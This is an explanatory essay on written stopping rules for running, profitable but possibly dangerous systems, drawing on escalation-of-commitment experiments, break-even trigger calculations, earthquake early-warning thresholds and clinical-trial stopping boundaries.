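# Written stopping rules and the willingness to halt costly systems when the evidence is unclear

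## Why operators keep a costly system running when the signals are unclear

A halt procedure is a set of instructions for stopping a system that is running, earning money and possibly dangerous. Airlines, oil companies, hospitals and stock exchanges have used such procedures for decades, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now write them too. The central part is usually a rule, set in advance, to stop if a stated condition holds. Organisations write these rules because people who run profitable systems often keep them running despite warning signs that look obvious afterwards. It is surprisingly hard to establish whether a written rule makes them more likely to stop.

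Halting a system brings an immediate, certain loss, and everyone knows who caused it. The harm that a halt might prevent is uncertain, lies in the future, and often falls on somebody else. If the halt does prevent it, nobody can point to the accident that did not occur. Operators therefore have to justify a loss if they halt the system, but usually have nothing to explain if they keep it running.

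A courier drives a van with a red engine-temperature light. The employer's rule is that if the light stays on for ten seconds, the courier must pull over and switch off the engine. Pulling over is a *halt*, meaning that all or part of a running system or planned release is stopped, at a loss to whoever runs it. The ten seconds of red light are the *trigger criterion*, a condition written down in advance that calls for a halt once it is met. The light is an *ambiguous signal* because it fits both a leaking radiator and a faulty sensor, and the courier can't tell which before having to decide. Stopping for a faulty sensor is a *false halt*, and driving on with a leaking radiator is a *missed halt*, even if the engine survives. If the light stays on for ten seconds on ten occasions in a year and the courier pulls over on four of them, the *compliance rate* is 40%.

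Both errors do harm. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, an experimental paper on repeated investment, describes them in business terms as giving up a successful course too early and persisting too long with a futile one. A courier who drives on is not necessarily being foolish, since sensors fail and parcels have to arrive. The question is why people so often choose to carry on when the evidence is unclear.

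### Escalation of commitment

Part of the explanation may be *escalation of commitment*, which means continuing or adding to a course of action after feedback that it is failing. Barry Staw, a researcher in organisational behaviour, gave the classic demonstration in 1976. He asked 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois to make financial decisions for an imaginary company with two divisions. Some students chose which division would receive $10 million, while others learned that another financial officer had already chosen. The students then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had recovered while the other declined, or the reverse. Finally, each student split a further $20 million between the two, and Staw measured how much went to the division chosen earlier.

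Students gave that division more if they had picked it themselves, and more if it had done badly. Those who had picked a losing division gave the most, and the increase was larger than the two effects added together. Staw's explanation was *self-justification*. Cutting off the money would mean admitting a mistake, so people protect their image of themselves as competent by finding reasons why the choice will still succeed, and they spend more on the strength of those reasons.

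Later replications have not fully reproduced the finding. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, reran the experiment with 400 online participants and nearly identical materials. People who had made the first choice themselves gave it $11.49 million of the next $20 million if it had done well, and $8.41 million if it had done badly. People who had inherited the choice gave it $9.02 million and $6.99 million. Responsibility mattered roughly as much as in 1976. But people gave less after bad results than after good ones, the opposite of what Staw's students did, and there was no sign that responsibility mattered more after failure than after success. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, the entry on Staw's paper in an online atlas of replications, lists two earlier attempts, one with mixed results and one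 that failed. In the failed attempt, reported in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021), the 365 participants showed no escalation and put more money where the prospects were better.

The remaining evidence supports a narrower claim than the textbook version. People tend to favour what they chose themselves, at least in some settings, but they do not seem to have any special attachment to failing projects. Even the preference for their own choices did not appear in another of the replications by Dhanda and colleagues, which involved a $10 bet on when a bus would come.

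For the operator of a profitable system, though, the narrow version may be more relevant. Such a system is doing well on the measure its operators watch most closely, profit, and one of them probably launched it. In the 2025 data, people gave the largest sums to options they had chosen themselves and that had produced good results. This suggests that success may do as much as stubbornness to keep a risky system running, although that is an inference from a budgeting exercise, and a warning of danger is a different kind of news from a poor profit figure.

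*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, covering a field then more than 35 years old. It sorts the causes of escalation into four groups: the project, the decision maker's psychology, the social setting and the organisation's structure. At the project level, escalation was greater when the decision was uncertain or performance was improving, and lower when people had a clear view of the risk or information about other uses for the money. The psychological factors associated with more escalation are common in established operations: money already sunk, time already invested, experience, confidence, responsibility for the original decision and nearness to completion. People who expected to regret their decision escalated less.

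An ambiguous signal leaves uncertainty high and the size of the risk unclear, and the project findings associate both conditions with more escalation. Experienced operators are, if anything, more inclined to continue. Among the social factors, group cohesion had the strongest association with escalation, while resistance from other people had little. If this carries over to dangerous systems, a colleague who voices doubts will often not change the decision.

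The meta-analysis has the weaknesses of the studies it included. Most experiments on escalation used hypothetical scenarios, as *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* points out, and almost none tested personal responsibility with real consequences. Sleesman and colleagues also concluded that the field had neglected social and structural causes in favour of projects and individual psychology. This neglect matters because social and structural causes are the ones that someone designing a halt procedure can most easily change.

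### Production pressure and the drift of warnings

*Production pressure* is the push to keep output going that comes from schedules, quotas, customers and bosses. It can lead people to take risks without anyone ordering them to. The courier's employer counts deliveries every evening but engines perhaps once a year, so it notices a late round the same day and doesn't notice a slightly overheated engine at all. Different people may also bear the costs. If the courier loses a bonus for lateness and the company pays for the engine, driving on can make sense for the courier but be bad for the company. Economists call this an agency problem. In the 2012 meta-analysis, agency problems had the strongest link to escalation of the few structural factors that researchers had studied.

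Past errors also influence whether operators keep a system running. In two experiments with managers of product innovation, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that persisting with a failing project and dropping a promising one had different effects on later escalation. If an organisation makes a fuss about every false halt, its people will probably remember that when they next decide whether to halt.

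Operators also get used to a warning when nothing bad follows it. The courier worries the first time the red light comes on, but by the tenth time, after nine uneventful trips, considers it normal for the van. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this the *normalization of deviance* in her study of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had found damage to the seals of the booster rockets after earlier flights, but those flights had all returned safely, and by the launch in January 1986 NASA was treating such damage as an acceptable risk.

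Some of this learning is reasonable, since a warning that keeps coming to nothing probably should be believed less than it was at first. The mistake is to lower that belief too far. Suppose the courier starts out thinking that a faulty sensor and a leaking radiator are equally likely, and suppose a leaking radiator ruins the engine on one trip in twenty. The chance of ten trips in a row without damage is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, if the radiator leaks, and 100% if the sensor is faulty. By Bayes' rule, the courier's belief in a leak should fall from 50% to 0.60 / (0.60 + 1), or about 37%. After twenty trips without damage it should still be about 26%, but few drivers would be that worried by then.

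A clean record proves less when the harm is rare, and the disasters that matter most are rare. Drift also combines with self-justification. After driving on nine times, the courier cannot stop on the tenth without raising the question of why the other nine were all right. This can go on for a long time. Sleesman, describing a later review of the research for the University of Delaware, mentions a hospital in England that kept up unsafe practices for more than a decade. The review also covered entrepreneurs, government agencies and climbers on Everest, and positivity was the factor common to all these settings.

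### How a written rule could change the decision

A rule written in advance is a form of *precommitment*, which means binding oneself to a decision, or to a way of deciding, before the evidence arrives. Such a rule could make people more likely to stop in at least three ways, which are easy to confuse and call for different designs.

The simplest is timing. Whoever writes the rule does so before the van is late, before there are nine earlier trips to defend, and without knowing whose round the halt will spoil. If timing is what matters, a rule should work even when it is private and nobody enforces it. The test is to give two groups the same evidence, have one of them write down a stopping point beforehand, and see whether that group stops sooner. It would also help to ask people for their threshold twice, once in advance and once with the light on. If the two answers are the same, the calmer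 moment added nothing. (Experiments of roughly this kind exist, and they come up when the question is who should set the rule.)

A written stopping rule can also shift the burden of proof, so that the person who wants to continue has to show that there is no danger, rather than the person who wants to stop having to show that there is. When the signal is ambiguous, neither can show much, so whoever has the burden tends to lose the argument. The rule should therefore make a large difference in unclear cases and very little in clear ones, where the evidence would have settled the matter anyway. A study could also test this by holding the trigger criterion constant and varying only what happens if nobody has made a case by the deadline.

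The strongest version of this is a *default to halt*, under which the system stops unless someone shows within a set time that it is safe to continue. However, such a default may make people more willing to continue. Feldman and Wong (2018), in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, asked people to imagine running a half-finished project to build a radar-scrambling device, just after a rival had launched a better one. In one version the project would close unless they authorised the next budget. In the other it would go on unless they ordered a stop. On a scale from 0 to 100, willingness to continue averaged 57 when continuing took an action and 40 when stopping did, the opposite of what one would expect from inertia. Three further experiments found smaller gaps, of about 9 to 11 points, and the pooled effect was modest (0.37 standard deviations). Feldman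 and Wong attribute the effect to people wanting to do something after bad news, when the only thing to do in the first version was to keep the project alive.

This finding does not rule out a default to halt, because the participants only had to authorise a budget, not provide evidence that the project was sound. It does suggest that a default anyone can lift with a signature may be worse than having no default, since it lets anxious people respond to their anxiety by choosing to continue. The default has to require evidence that the system is sound before anyone can keep it running.

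Last, a written rule can protect people from blame for stopping. A courier who pulls over on a hunch has to defend a personal judgement, while one who pulls over because the light stayed on for ten seconds has followed instructions. If the sensor turns out to be faulty, the complaint belongs with whoever wrote those instructions. If this protection is what matters, the rule should help people with the least standing most, such as juniors and contractors, and do little for someone whose decision nobody will ever review. It should also stop working soon after a manager punishes the first false halt, whatever the document says. Publicity can also make it harder to continue. *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* lists publicly stated stopping points among the forces that push a decider to quit, because carrying on past a limit that everyone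 knows about is politically damaging.

A good rule probably does some of all three, so when one succeeds, it is hard to tell why. An airline or hospital that introduces a written criterion usually adds training and management backing at the same time.

### Two ways of counting halts

The compliance rate and the overall halt rate can move in opposite directions. The compliance rate is how often people halt when the criterion is met, while the overall halt rate is how often they halt at all. In an example with invented figures, a fleet of vans makes 1,000 trips under each of three rules, and the drivers stop only when the rule calls for it.

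| Rule for stopping | Trips on which the criterion was met | Halts | Compliance rate | Halts per 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light on for a full minute | 5 | 5 | 100% | 5 |
| Light on for ten seconds | 20 | 12 | 60% | 12 |
| Any flicker of the light | 200 | 40 | 20% | 40 |

The rule with perfect compliance produces the fewest halts, and drivers who ignore four out of five flickers still stop more often than anyone else. A company could get a good compliance figure by writing a criterion so extreme that it almost never applies. Neither column shows whether the halts were the right ones. Judging that requires knowing which vans had leaking radiators, and operators often never find out.

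A compliance rate also needs different records from an overall halt rate, which needs only a list of halts and some count of how long the system ran. To calculate compliance, operators need a record of every time people carried on after the criterion was met, and nobody has a motive to write that down. Airlines can calculate a compliance rate for go-arounds (landings that the crew break off in the air) because onboard recorders log every approach, but many other industries have records only of halts.

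Researchers cannot compare compliance between a group with a written stopping rule and a group without one, because people cannot comply with a criterion they were never given. They have to compare overall halt rates instead, or apply the criterion afterwards to the group without the rule.

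## Deciding who sets the stopping rule

Anyone designing a halt procedure has to decide early who will write the stopping rule. In the case of a delivery van, the courier, who knows the van, could write it, or the employer could write it and give it to the courier. The employer could also do without a rule and have the courier phone a dispatcher, who would decide whether to stop the van without ever having driven it. Researchers have compared arrangements like these in experiments, mostly by asking managers and students whether to keep funding a disappointing product.

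The same experiments help show whether choosing a written rule in a calm moment is enough to make it work. If so, a self-set rule should do about as well as an imposed one.

### Five aids for executives with a failing product

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, ran controlled experiments in which senior executives managed a failing new product. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, adapted their materials to a company that makes emission valves for cars. Participants in Liang's version read market and competition forecasts, decide as product manager whether to launch, and then learn what happened over the next two years. Market share is below plan and falling, and they must choose whether to continue or stop.

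The executives showed a strong bias towards continuing, and Boulding and colleagues tried five ways of reducing it. Spelling out the uncertainty and what could go wrong made little difference, and neither did pointing out what the money could earn elsewhere. Asking executives to write their own stopping rule at launch also did little. Committing them at launch to a rule that was already fixed worked better, and bringing in a new person to make the later decision worked slightly better still. None of the five methods removed the bias completely when compared with the control condition.

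Executives who set their own stopping rule had a calm moment in which to do it, but most of the bias remained, so a calm moment doesn't seem to be enough. In *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, Pala, Vriens and Vennix report Boulding and colleagues' explanation that managers distort new information to justify staying, so better information just gives them more to distort. A fixed rule and a new decision maker both make the decision depend less on the original manager's reading of the figures. Managers who believe they can control the uncertainties also keep escalating.

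Information from outside may still help a little. Pala and colleagues asked business students to play long-standing board members of a supermarket chain who had backed a discount strategy. After bad results, students with no aid put an average of €624,000 out of a possible €1 million into the strategy. Those given a list of important factors to monitor put in €489,000, and those given a diagram of how the factors affected one another put in €433,000. The evidence that the list reduced spending was statistically weak, though, and students in all three groups kept spending large sums on a failing strategy.

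### Minimum targets that people set for themselves

An earlier experiment, by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw in 1992, points the other way. They compared six techniques for reducing escalation after bad feedback. In one, decision makers wrote down minimum targets and accepted that missing them would lead to a change of policy. According to Pala and colleagues, these people put less money into the losing option. Easing people's worries about having to justify themselves also worked, as did telling them they would be evaluated on how they reached their decision. Telling people to list the pros and cons of each option in detail did not help, and holding them accountable for the outcome of their first choice made escalation worse.

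The minimum targets were self-set, so this result seems to conflict directly with the executives' results. Part of the conflict may come from what each team measured. Simonson and Staw measured how much money people allocated, while Boulding and colleagues measured whether people stopped. A manager who has missed a self-set target can respect it by trimming the budget, and a "change in policy" allows that. An operator deciding whether to shut something down often has no partial option.

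The 1992 results are also less secure than they once seemed. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, the replication atlas's entry on the paper, lists a single replication, from 2021, in which Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested the two accountability techniques. They found no effect, either when they kept as close as they could to the original materials or when they tried a stronger version. The atlas lists no attempt to repeat the minimum-target result. The experiments with executives are probably the better guide for someone designing halts, because they measured stopping and tested people who manage for a living, but they too are limited evidence for a general law.

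### Why the author of the rule might matter

Suppose the employer asks the courier to write the rule for the engine light. The courier may choose a lenient one, such as stopping after five minutes of red light. In *An Experimental Analysis of the Prize-Probability Tradeoff in Stopping Problems*, Antler and Arad (2022) studied how people commit themselves in advance when they face a series of independent lotteries. Each participant chose a gain and a loss at which the series would end. A small share consistently set a larger limit for gains than for losses. A larger share consistently did the reverse, so it would take a bigger loss than gain to make them quit. A wide loss limit is not foolish in a lottery, but an operator with the same habit would write a stopping rule that almost never applies.

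The courier can also reinterpret the rule later, perhaps by saying it was meant for flat roads and not for hills. Nobody is better placed to explain what the rule was supposed to mean, because the courier wrote it, but the courier also wants to finish the round. This fits Boulding and colleagues' conclusion about distorted information, since a manager who can distort sales figures can presumably reinterpret a private rule too.

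Writing a target may make people attached to it. *The Role of Goal Source in Escalation of Commitment* (Lee, Keil and colleagues, 2024) compared goals that people set themselves, were assigned or inherited. According to a summary by Nickel and colleagues, two experiments with 208 people found that escalation was highest with self-set goals, lower with assigned ones and lowest with inherited ones, and that responsibility did not explain the pattern. The finding may not apply fully to stopping rules, because a goal is something to reach and a stopping rule is a limit. It would apply best where people come to treat the limit as a goal. Liang found signs of this even with an imposed rule, which backfired when results were just below the threshold.

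A rule that people set for themselves also gives them little protection from blame, because a courier who stops because of one has to defend both the rule and the decision to follow it.

These explanations call for different remedies. If the problem is leniency, an outsider only needs to check the number. If the problem is reinterpretation, the team can choose the number but must not be able to change it afterwards. Attachment would be a reason to have somebody else write the whole rule, and fear of blame would be a reason to have a manager sign it. An experiment could separate some of these explanations by giving the thresholds one group of managers wrote to a second group as company policy. If both groups stopped equally often, the usual weakness of self-set rules would lie in the numbers people choose. If the second group stopped more often, who wrote the rule would matter even when the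 number was the same.

### If-then plans

A team can also adopt a rule that somebody else has worded. Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer (2015), in *Attenuating the Escalation of Commitment to a Faltering Project in Decision-Making Groups*, tested this with students in groups of three, who played a city council committee in charge of building a kindergarten. In each of three rounds, the members read news about the project, discussed it and agreed unanimously on how much of a budget to spend on it. The news was good in the first round, mixed in the second and mostly bad in the third, when it included oil contamination in the sandbox. Continuing as planned required at least half of the budget in each round.

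In the first experiment, all 39 groups adopted the goal of making the best investment decision in each round. Some groups added the intention to judge the project as neutral observers who were not responsible for earlier decisions. Others put the same intention in if-then form: if they were about to make an investment decision, then they would judge as neutral observers. Members learned their sentence by repeating it silently, imagining themselves acting on it and writing it down twice. The groups with the if-then plan reduced their spending in the second and third rounds, while those with the plain intention kept theirs high.

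A second experiment, with 46 groups, compared the plan with the bare goal of deciding well and with no goal. This time the experimenters explained that spending less would only slow the building work. Groups with the plan held their spending steady, while the others increased theirs as the news got worse. In the last round, spending by groups with the plan differed statistically significantly from spending by groups with no goal (p = 0.039), but not from spending by groups with the bare goal (p = 0.081). No group in this experiment had the neutral-observer idea as a plain intention, so the evidence that the if-then form matters comes from the 39 groups in the first experiment.

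Wieber and colleagues explain the effect by an *implementation intention*, a plan that ties a response to a specific situation. Naming the situation helps people notice it sooner, and linking it to a response makes the response start more or less automatically, so nobody has to remember the plan in the middle of an argument. This should help groups in particular, because discussion takes up attention. The second experiment gave some support to the idea that the plan helps people notice the situation, since people with the plan were quicker to recognise words such as "decide" and "invest". It did not test whether they took the neutral perspective automatically.

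The plan specified how to judge the project but left the decision open. No group in either experiment spent less than half of its budget, so none halted the kindergarten, regardless of the oil. Wieber and colleagues consider this reasonable, since nothing in the scenario indicated that the project was doomed. But their experiments show how to restrain spending on a doubtful project, and provide little evidence about how to get anyone to stop one.

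Plans to act and plans to think can lead to different decisions from the same evidence. *Planning to deliberate thoroughly* (Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer, 2017) describes an earlier experiment by Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen in which people answered knowledge questions using a strategy they had chosen. Some planned to switch strategies if they got disappointing feedback, while others planned to think about how their strategy had been going. After a poor overall result, the first group switched even if their recent scores had been improving. The second group switched only if their recent scores had also been getting worse.

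An operator with an ambiguous signal, one bad reading among some reassuring ones, is in a similar position. An operator who has planned to halt will do so, while one who has planned to reflect may be persuaded by the reassuring readings. That is an advantage if the readings are sound, but a weakness if the operator has spent months learning to find them persuasive.

Reflection can still reduce escalation. Doerflinger and colleagues had people adopt a plan to deliberate thoroughly if things looked unfavourable. They tested this first with 83 participants in a version of Staw's budgeting exercise, then in two experiments using a poker-based card game with real rewards. In all three, the plan made people less inclined to stick to a failing course. The researchers supplied the wording, however, so the results support giving people a well-made plan but don't show that people would write a good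 one themselves.

### Handing the decision to someone new

Boulding and colleagues got their best result by replacing the decision maker. The usual explanation is that newcomers have no mistake of their own to justify. The benefit may be modest, since people in the replication by Dhanda and colleagues still gave a lot of money to losing choices they had inherited. FORRT records a mixed outcome for a 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt on whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation.

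Newcomers may share the optimism of the people who made the original decision. Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), in *Stuck in the Past*, varied how involved managers were in the decision to launch a product, how favourable their initial beliefs about it were and how badly it then did. Managers who started out with a good opinion of the product escalated even if they had not been involved in the launch, because they gave that opinion too much weight when the bad news came. *Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) reports a similar result from two experiments. People who had not made the original choice but favoured it reinvested about as much as those who had made it, and responsibility had no additional effect once the researchers took preferences into account.

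*Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, a more recent paper, disputes that last point. In its paid tasks, people reinvested more after making the first decision themselves, even compared with rounds in which they knew a computer had made the best possible first decision. Preference for the original choice could not explain the whole difference. Both explanations could be partly right, and under either one, a newcomer who already likes the project is a poor safeguard.

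It would therefore be better for the courier's employer to show the dispatcher the temperature readings before the courier explains them away. A dispatcher who has heard nine stories dismissing the light as silly is already familiar with the belief behind the decision, even if the decision itself is new to them.

A stopping rule and a new decision maker are the two strongest aids, but combining them may not double the benefit. In Liang's experiment with 128 MBA students, when there was no stopping rule, people who had not launched the product were more likely to stop it than people who had. When there was a rule and results fell just short of its threshold, newcomers also tended to continue. Apparently, a new decision maker can inherit a misleading reference point along with the project.

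### From paper cases to running systems

Senior executives represent operators better than undergraduates do, but an executive reading a case still risks nothing by stopping. Liang's exercise took about half an hour, and no customer complained, no colleague lost a bonus and no superior asked for an explanation. An imposed rule may look stronger in such a study than it would at work, because participants lose nothing by obeying it and came expecting to follow the instructions of the researcher who imposed it.

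Stopping is also the right answer in these cases. In the one Biyalogorsky and colleagues describe, the figures show that the company would do better to abandon the product and use the assets elsewhere. An aid that made managers stop every product, including good ones, would therefore score perfectly. Operators facing an ambiguous signal do not know whether stopping is right, and they bear the losses from unnecessary halts. The card game used by Doerflinger and colleagues is more informative here, because chance determined the new information and players had to use it to decide well.

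Abandoning a product is also usually final, whereas many halts of running systems last minutes or days. A courier who pulls over can check the engine and drive on. This should make stopping easier than it was for the executives. But operators face the choice repeatedly, often with seconds to decide, and the experiments provide little evidence of how well a rule works after dozens of uses.

There are some reasons to think the findings carry over. The effect of personal responsibility appears in tasks with small real payments. Dunegan, a management researcher, tested in a functioning organisation two of the standard prescriptions for managing escalation, because most of the research behind them had used students. Dunegan found conditional support for separating responsibility for the first decision from responsibility for later ones, but none for reducing the risk of project failure. The case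 for changing who decides therefore has some support outside the laboratory, but the comparison between self-set and imposed rules still rests mainly on managers responding to paper cases.

### What an operating team can write for itself

The operating team should still have a say. The courier knows that the light flickers on steep hills and that it once stayed on because of a loose wire, and a rule written without that knowledge may rely on the wrong signal. But the experiments give reason to doubt the team's choice of how bad things must get before it stops. Adding more members of the same team probably won't fix this. Nickel and colleagues review a 2022 study in which team recommendations made entrepreneurs, especially experienced ones, more likely to persist with losing projects.

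The team could sensibly propose the signals and describe what normal looks like, while someone else sets the threshold and controls any later change to it. None of these experiments tested that arrangement, so it is an inference from how the separate parts performed. The arrangement also depends heavily on who sets the threshold. The researchers who imposed stopping rules had no stake in the product, but an employer who counts deliveries every evening has a stake in the round and might well let the light stay on longer than the courier would. The workshop that has to replace the engines would be a better choice.

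## Choosing the trigger level

The workshop or employer setting the threshold has to express a worry as a number. The right number depends on how likely the harm is, how large it would be and how much a halt would cost. It is often far below the point at which an accident seems likely.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a halt costs C whether or not the danger is real, and averts a harm of size L if it is. Let p be the probability, given everything the operator knows, that the harm will happen if the system keeps running. Halting costs C for certain. Continuing costs L with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is p × L. Halting is therefore cheaper on average when

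p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L.

The ratio C / L is the *break-even probability*. In an invented example, halting a chemical plant for a day costs $6 million, and halting on a dangerous day averts an explosion that would cost $400 million. The break-even probability is 6 / 400, or 1.5%. On an ordinary day the chance of danger is 0.5%, so continuing has an expected cost of $2 million, less than the cost of halting, and the plant should run.

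The plant also has an alarm, which sounds on 80% of dangerous days and 10% of safe ones. Out of 10,000 days, 50 are dangerous and 9,950 are safe, so the alarm sounds on 40 dangerous days and 995 safe ones. The probability of danger after an alarm is therefore 40 in 1,035, or about 3.9%. That is well above 1.5%, and continuing after an alarm has an expected cost of about $15.5 million, so the operator should halt, even though about 96% of these halts will happen on safe days.

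The policy still pays for itself. If the plant never halted, the 50 explosions would cost $20 billion. If it halts at every alarm, it spends $6.2 billion on halts and loses $4 billion in the ten explosions that the alarm misses, so it roughly halves its losses. A manager who looked only at the list of halts would see 995 wasted days and might well disconnect the alarm. (Whether so many false alarms wear down people's responses is a separate problem.)

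If an operator waits to halt until danger is more likely than not, they are using a break-even probability of 50%. In this plant, that would make sense only if the explosion cost $12 million.

Nobody knows these quantities exactly, but halting remains the better choice even if the estimates are far off. With a 3.9% chance of danger, it is better as long as the explosion would cost more than about $155 million. Alternatively, it would still be better if the chance of danger on an ordinary day were as low as 0.2%. The decision depends more on whose losses count. If the company would bear only $100 million of the harm and its neighbours the rest, its own break-even probability would be 6%. The chance of danger is below that, so the company would save money by ignoring the alarm. Better sensors would not remove this agency problem.

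The p in the formula is the probability of harm, which can be much smaller than the probability of a fault. The courier who thought a leaking radiator as likely as a faulty sensor, and expected a leak to ruin the engine on one trip in twenty, faced a 2.5% chance of losing the engine on the next trip. If stopping costs £60 and an engine £4,000, the break-even probability is again 1.5%, and the courier should pull over. After ten trips without damage, the chance has fallen to about 1.9%, which is still high enough to justify stopping. After twenty it is about 1.3%, and driving on is reasonable if only the next trip counts. But if stopping gets the radiator repaired, it also protects the engine on all later trips, which makes L larger and the trigger lower.

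Partial halts can have lower triggers. Suppose running the plant at reduced pressure for a day would cost $1.5 million and avert half of the harm. Reduced pressure is then the cheapest choice when the chance of danger is between 0.75% and 2.25%, and a full halt is cheapest above that. An operator with the option of a partial halt should therefore write two triggers, one for the partial halt and one for the full halt.

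### What it costs to demand more certainty

Earthquake warning systems must make this choice within a few seconds. In *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) imagined a system that knows the size and location of every earthquake as soon as it begins. Even this system would make mistakes, because the shaking at any one place typically differs from the best prediction by a factor of about two. They simulated 10 million earthquakes across California and counted the outcomes for a user who suffers damage when ground acceleration exceeds a fifth of gravity.

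| Probability of damaging shaking at which the user acts | Damaging earthquakes caught | Alerts that prove false | Reduction in losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 6% | 2% |
| 50% | 28% | 31% | 28% |
| 10% | 73% | 70% | 71% |
| 5% | 84% | 79% | 80% |

The last column assumes that damage costs 100 times as much as acting. Minson and colleagues give the loss reductions for the 50% and 5% triggers; the other two reductions and the 84% figure come from their formula. A user who acts only when nearly certain is almost always right but gets almost no protection, while one who acts at 5% is wrong about four times out of five but avoids most of the loss. At this cost ratio, the break-even probability is 1%, so even the 5% trigger is somewhat high.

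The 50% trigger misses many damaging cases, even though it seems sensible to act when the predicted shaking reaches the level that does damage. Small earthquakes vastly outnumber large ones, so although only a tiny fraction of the small ones shake the ground far harder than predicted, that fraction accounts for most of the damaging cases. In other systems where mild warning signs are much more common than severe ones, a trigger set at the level where harm is expected may also miss most of the harm.

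Low triggers do not suit everyone. Minson and colleagues describe a printer who can stop the presses for $200 to avoid a $1,000 jam. Stopping saves money on average only if the chance of a jam is above 20%, and even flawless warnings could prevent only 80% of the loss, because each stop costs $200. Minson and colleagues doubt that such warnings are much use to nuclear power plants, where an emergency shutdown costs more than $250 million.

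### Waiting for a second alarm

An operator who has heard one alarm will often want another before stopping. Suppose the chemical plant has a second alarm with the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the first's. Both alarms sound on 32 of the 50 dangerous days and on about 100 of the 9,950 safe ones. When both sound, the probability of danger is therefore about 24%. Requiring both alarms reduces false halts from 995 to about 100, but the plant misses eight more dangerous days.

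Waiting for a second reading is worthwhile if it arrives before anything can explode. Those eight explosions cost $3.2 billion, but the plant saves about $5.4 billion on halts. The 3.9% calculation showed only that halting is better than continuing without a check. A quick check that could change the decision may be better than both. If the second alarm does not sound, the chance of danger drops to 0.9%, and the plant can keep running.

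Waiting for a second reading risks an explosion before that reading arrives. If the chance of this on a dangerous day is more than about 18%, halting at the first alarm is cheaper. An operator who wants to wait should therefore know how fast the danger develops and set a deadline for the second reading.

It matters just as much that the two alarms are independent, because alarms that share a wire or an assumption tend to be wrong together. Suppose that after a false first alarm the second also sounds half the time, instead of one time in ten. If both alarms sound, the chance of danger is then only 6%. If the second is silent, the chance is still about 1.6%, just above break-even. The operator should halt in either case, and so has no reason to wait for the second alarm.

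InCare, a clinical trial of extra care after emergency abdominal surgery, had a rule of this kind. Its protocol, *Effect of intermediate care on mortality following emergency abdominal surgery*, schedules a first check on deaths after about 200 patients. If the difference between the groups is so large that chance alone would produce it less than once in a thousand times, the monitoring committee checks again at about 300 patients. It can advise stopping only if the second result is equally strong. This protects less well against a chance result than two independent checks would, because about 200 of the 300 patients count in both. Waiting for the second check also exposes more patients to the extra care if it is harmful.

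### Checking again and again

The plant's error rates describe one check a day. Suppose the operator instead checks five times a day and halts at any alarm, and that each check has the same error rates and errs independently. The chance of at least one false alarm on a safe day is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With twenty checks it is 88%. The extra checks also catch nearly every dangerous day, up from 80% with one check. But an operator who knows only that at least one of the day's five checks set off the alarm should put the chance of danger at about 1.2%. That is below break-even, so the alarm is no longer worth obeying.

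The fault lies in the rule, because more information cannot by itself make a decision worse. A rule of halting at any alarm ignores all the checks that stayed silent, and each of those was evidence of safety. If the first check is silent and the second sounds, the chance of danger is 0.9%, just as it was when the alarms came in the opposite order. An operator who kept count would carry on. (If a danger can arise between checks, earlier silence is less reassuring.)

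Researchers running clinical trials face the same problem, since they want to stop early if a treatment is clearly working or clearly doing harm. They usually compare two groups of patients using a *z-score*, which is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error. If the treatment does nothing, a single test gives a z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction 5% of the time. According to the University of Washington's *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a set of course slides, the chance of crossing that line at some point rises to 8.3% with two equally spaced looks at the data, 14.2% with five and 24.8% with twenty. It rises more slowly than in the plant because each look includes the data from earlier ones, but a false positive is still certain with unlimited looks.

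Trials handle this with stopping boundaries fixed in advance, which make each look harder to pass so that the whole series has the intended error rate. The O'Brien-Fleming boundary, published in 1979, is very strict at first and then relaxes. For five equally spaced looks and a total false-positive rate of 5%, counting both directions, it requires these z-scores:

| Look | Share of planned data collected | Z-score needed to stop |
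|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 |

Each figure is the first one divided by the square root of the look's number. A z-score of 2.5 would therefore stop the trial at the fourth look but not at the third. The last figure is close to the ordinary 1.96, so the early looks require few extra patients. In one example with four looks, the trial needs 168 patients in each group instead of 165. In 1977, Pocock proposed an alternative that uses the same z-score at every look, 2.41 if there are five. A similar boundary would raise the number in the four-look example to about 195 patients in each group, and Pocock now recommends against the method.

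Later methods let researchers change how often and when they check the data, as long as the results so far do not influence the change. Operators easily break this condition because they tend to check more often when the readings look bad.

The slides also describe a trial in which having a boundary may have affected the decision. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats in heart attack survivors. Doctors were so sure the drugs would help that some considered it unethical to withhold them. In September 1988 the trial's monitoring board approved a stopping plan and then looked at the results, without knowing which group was taking the drugs. One group had 3 sudden deaths or cardiac arrests among 576 patients, and the other had 19 among 571. The z-score was 3.43, above the boundary of 3.22 that the plan would have set, but no boundary was yet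 in force. The board decided not to stop the trial, whichever group was on the drugs.

At the next meeting, seven months later, the z-score had slipped to 3.22, but the boundary was now in force at 2.97, so the results had crossed it. The board learned that the group with more deaths was the one taking the drugs. It checked for mislabelled pills and faulty randomisation, found neither, and halted two of the three drugs. The z-score was slightly lower than when the board had let the trial continue, but there were more than twice as many events by then and the board knew which group was which, so the halt can't be attributed to the boundary alone.

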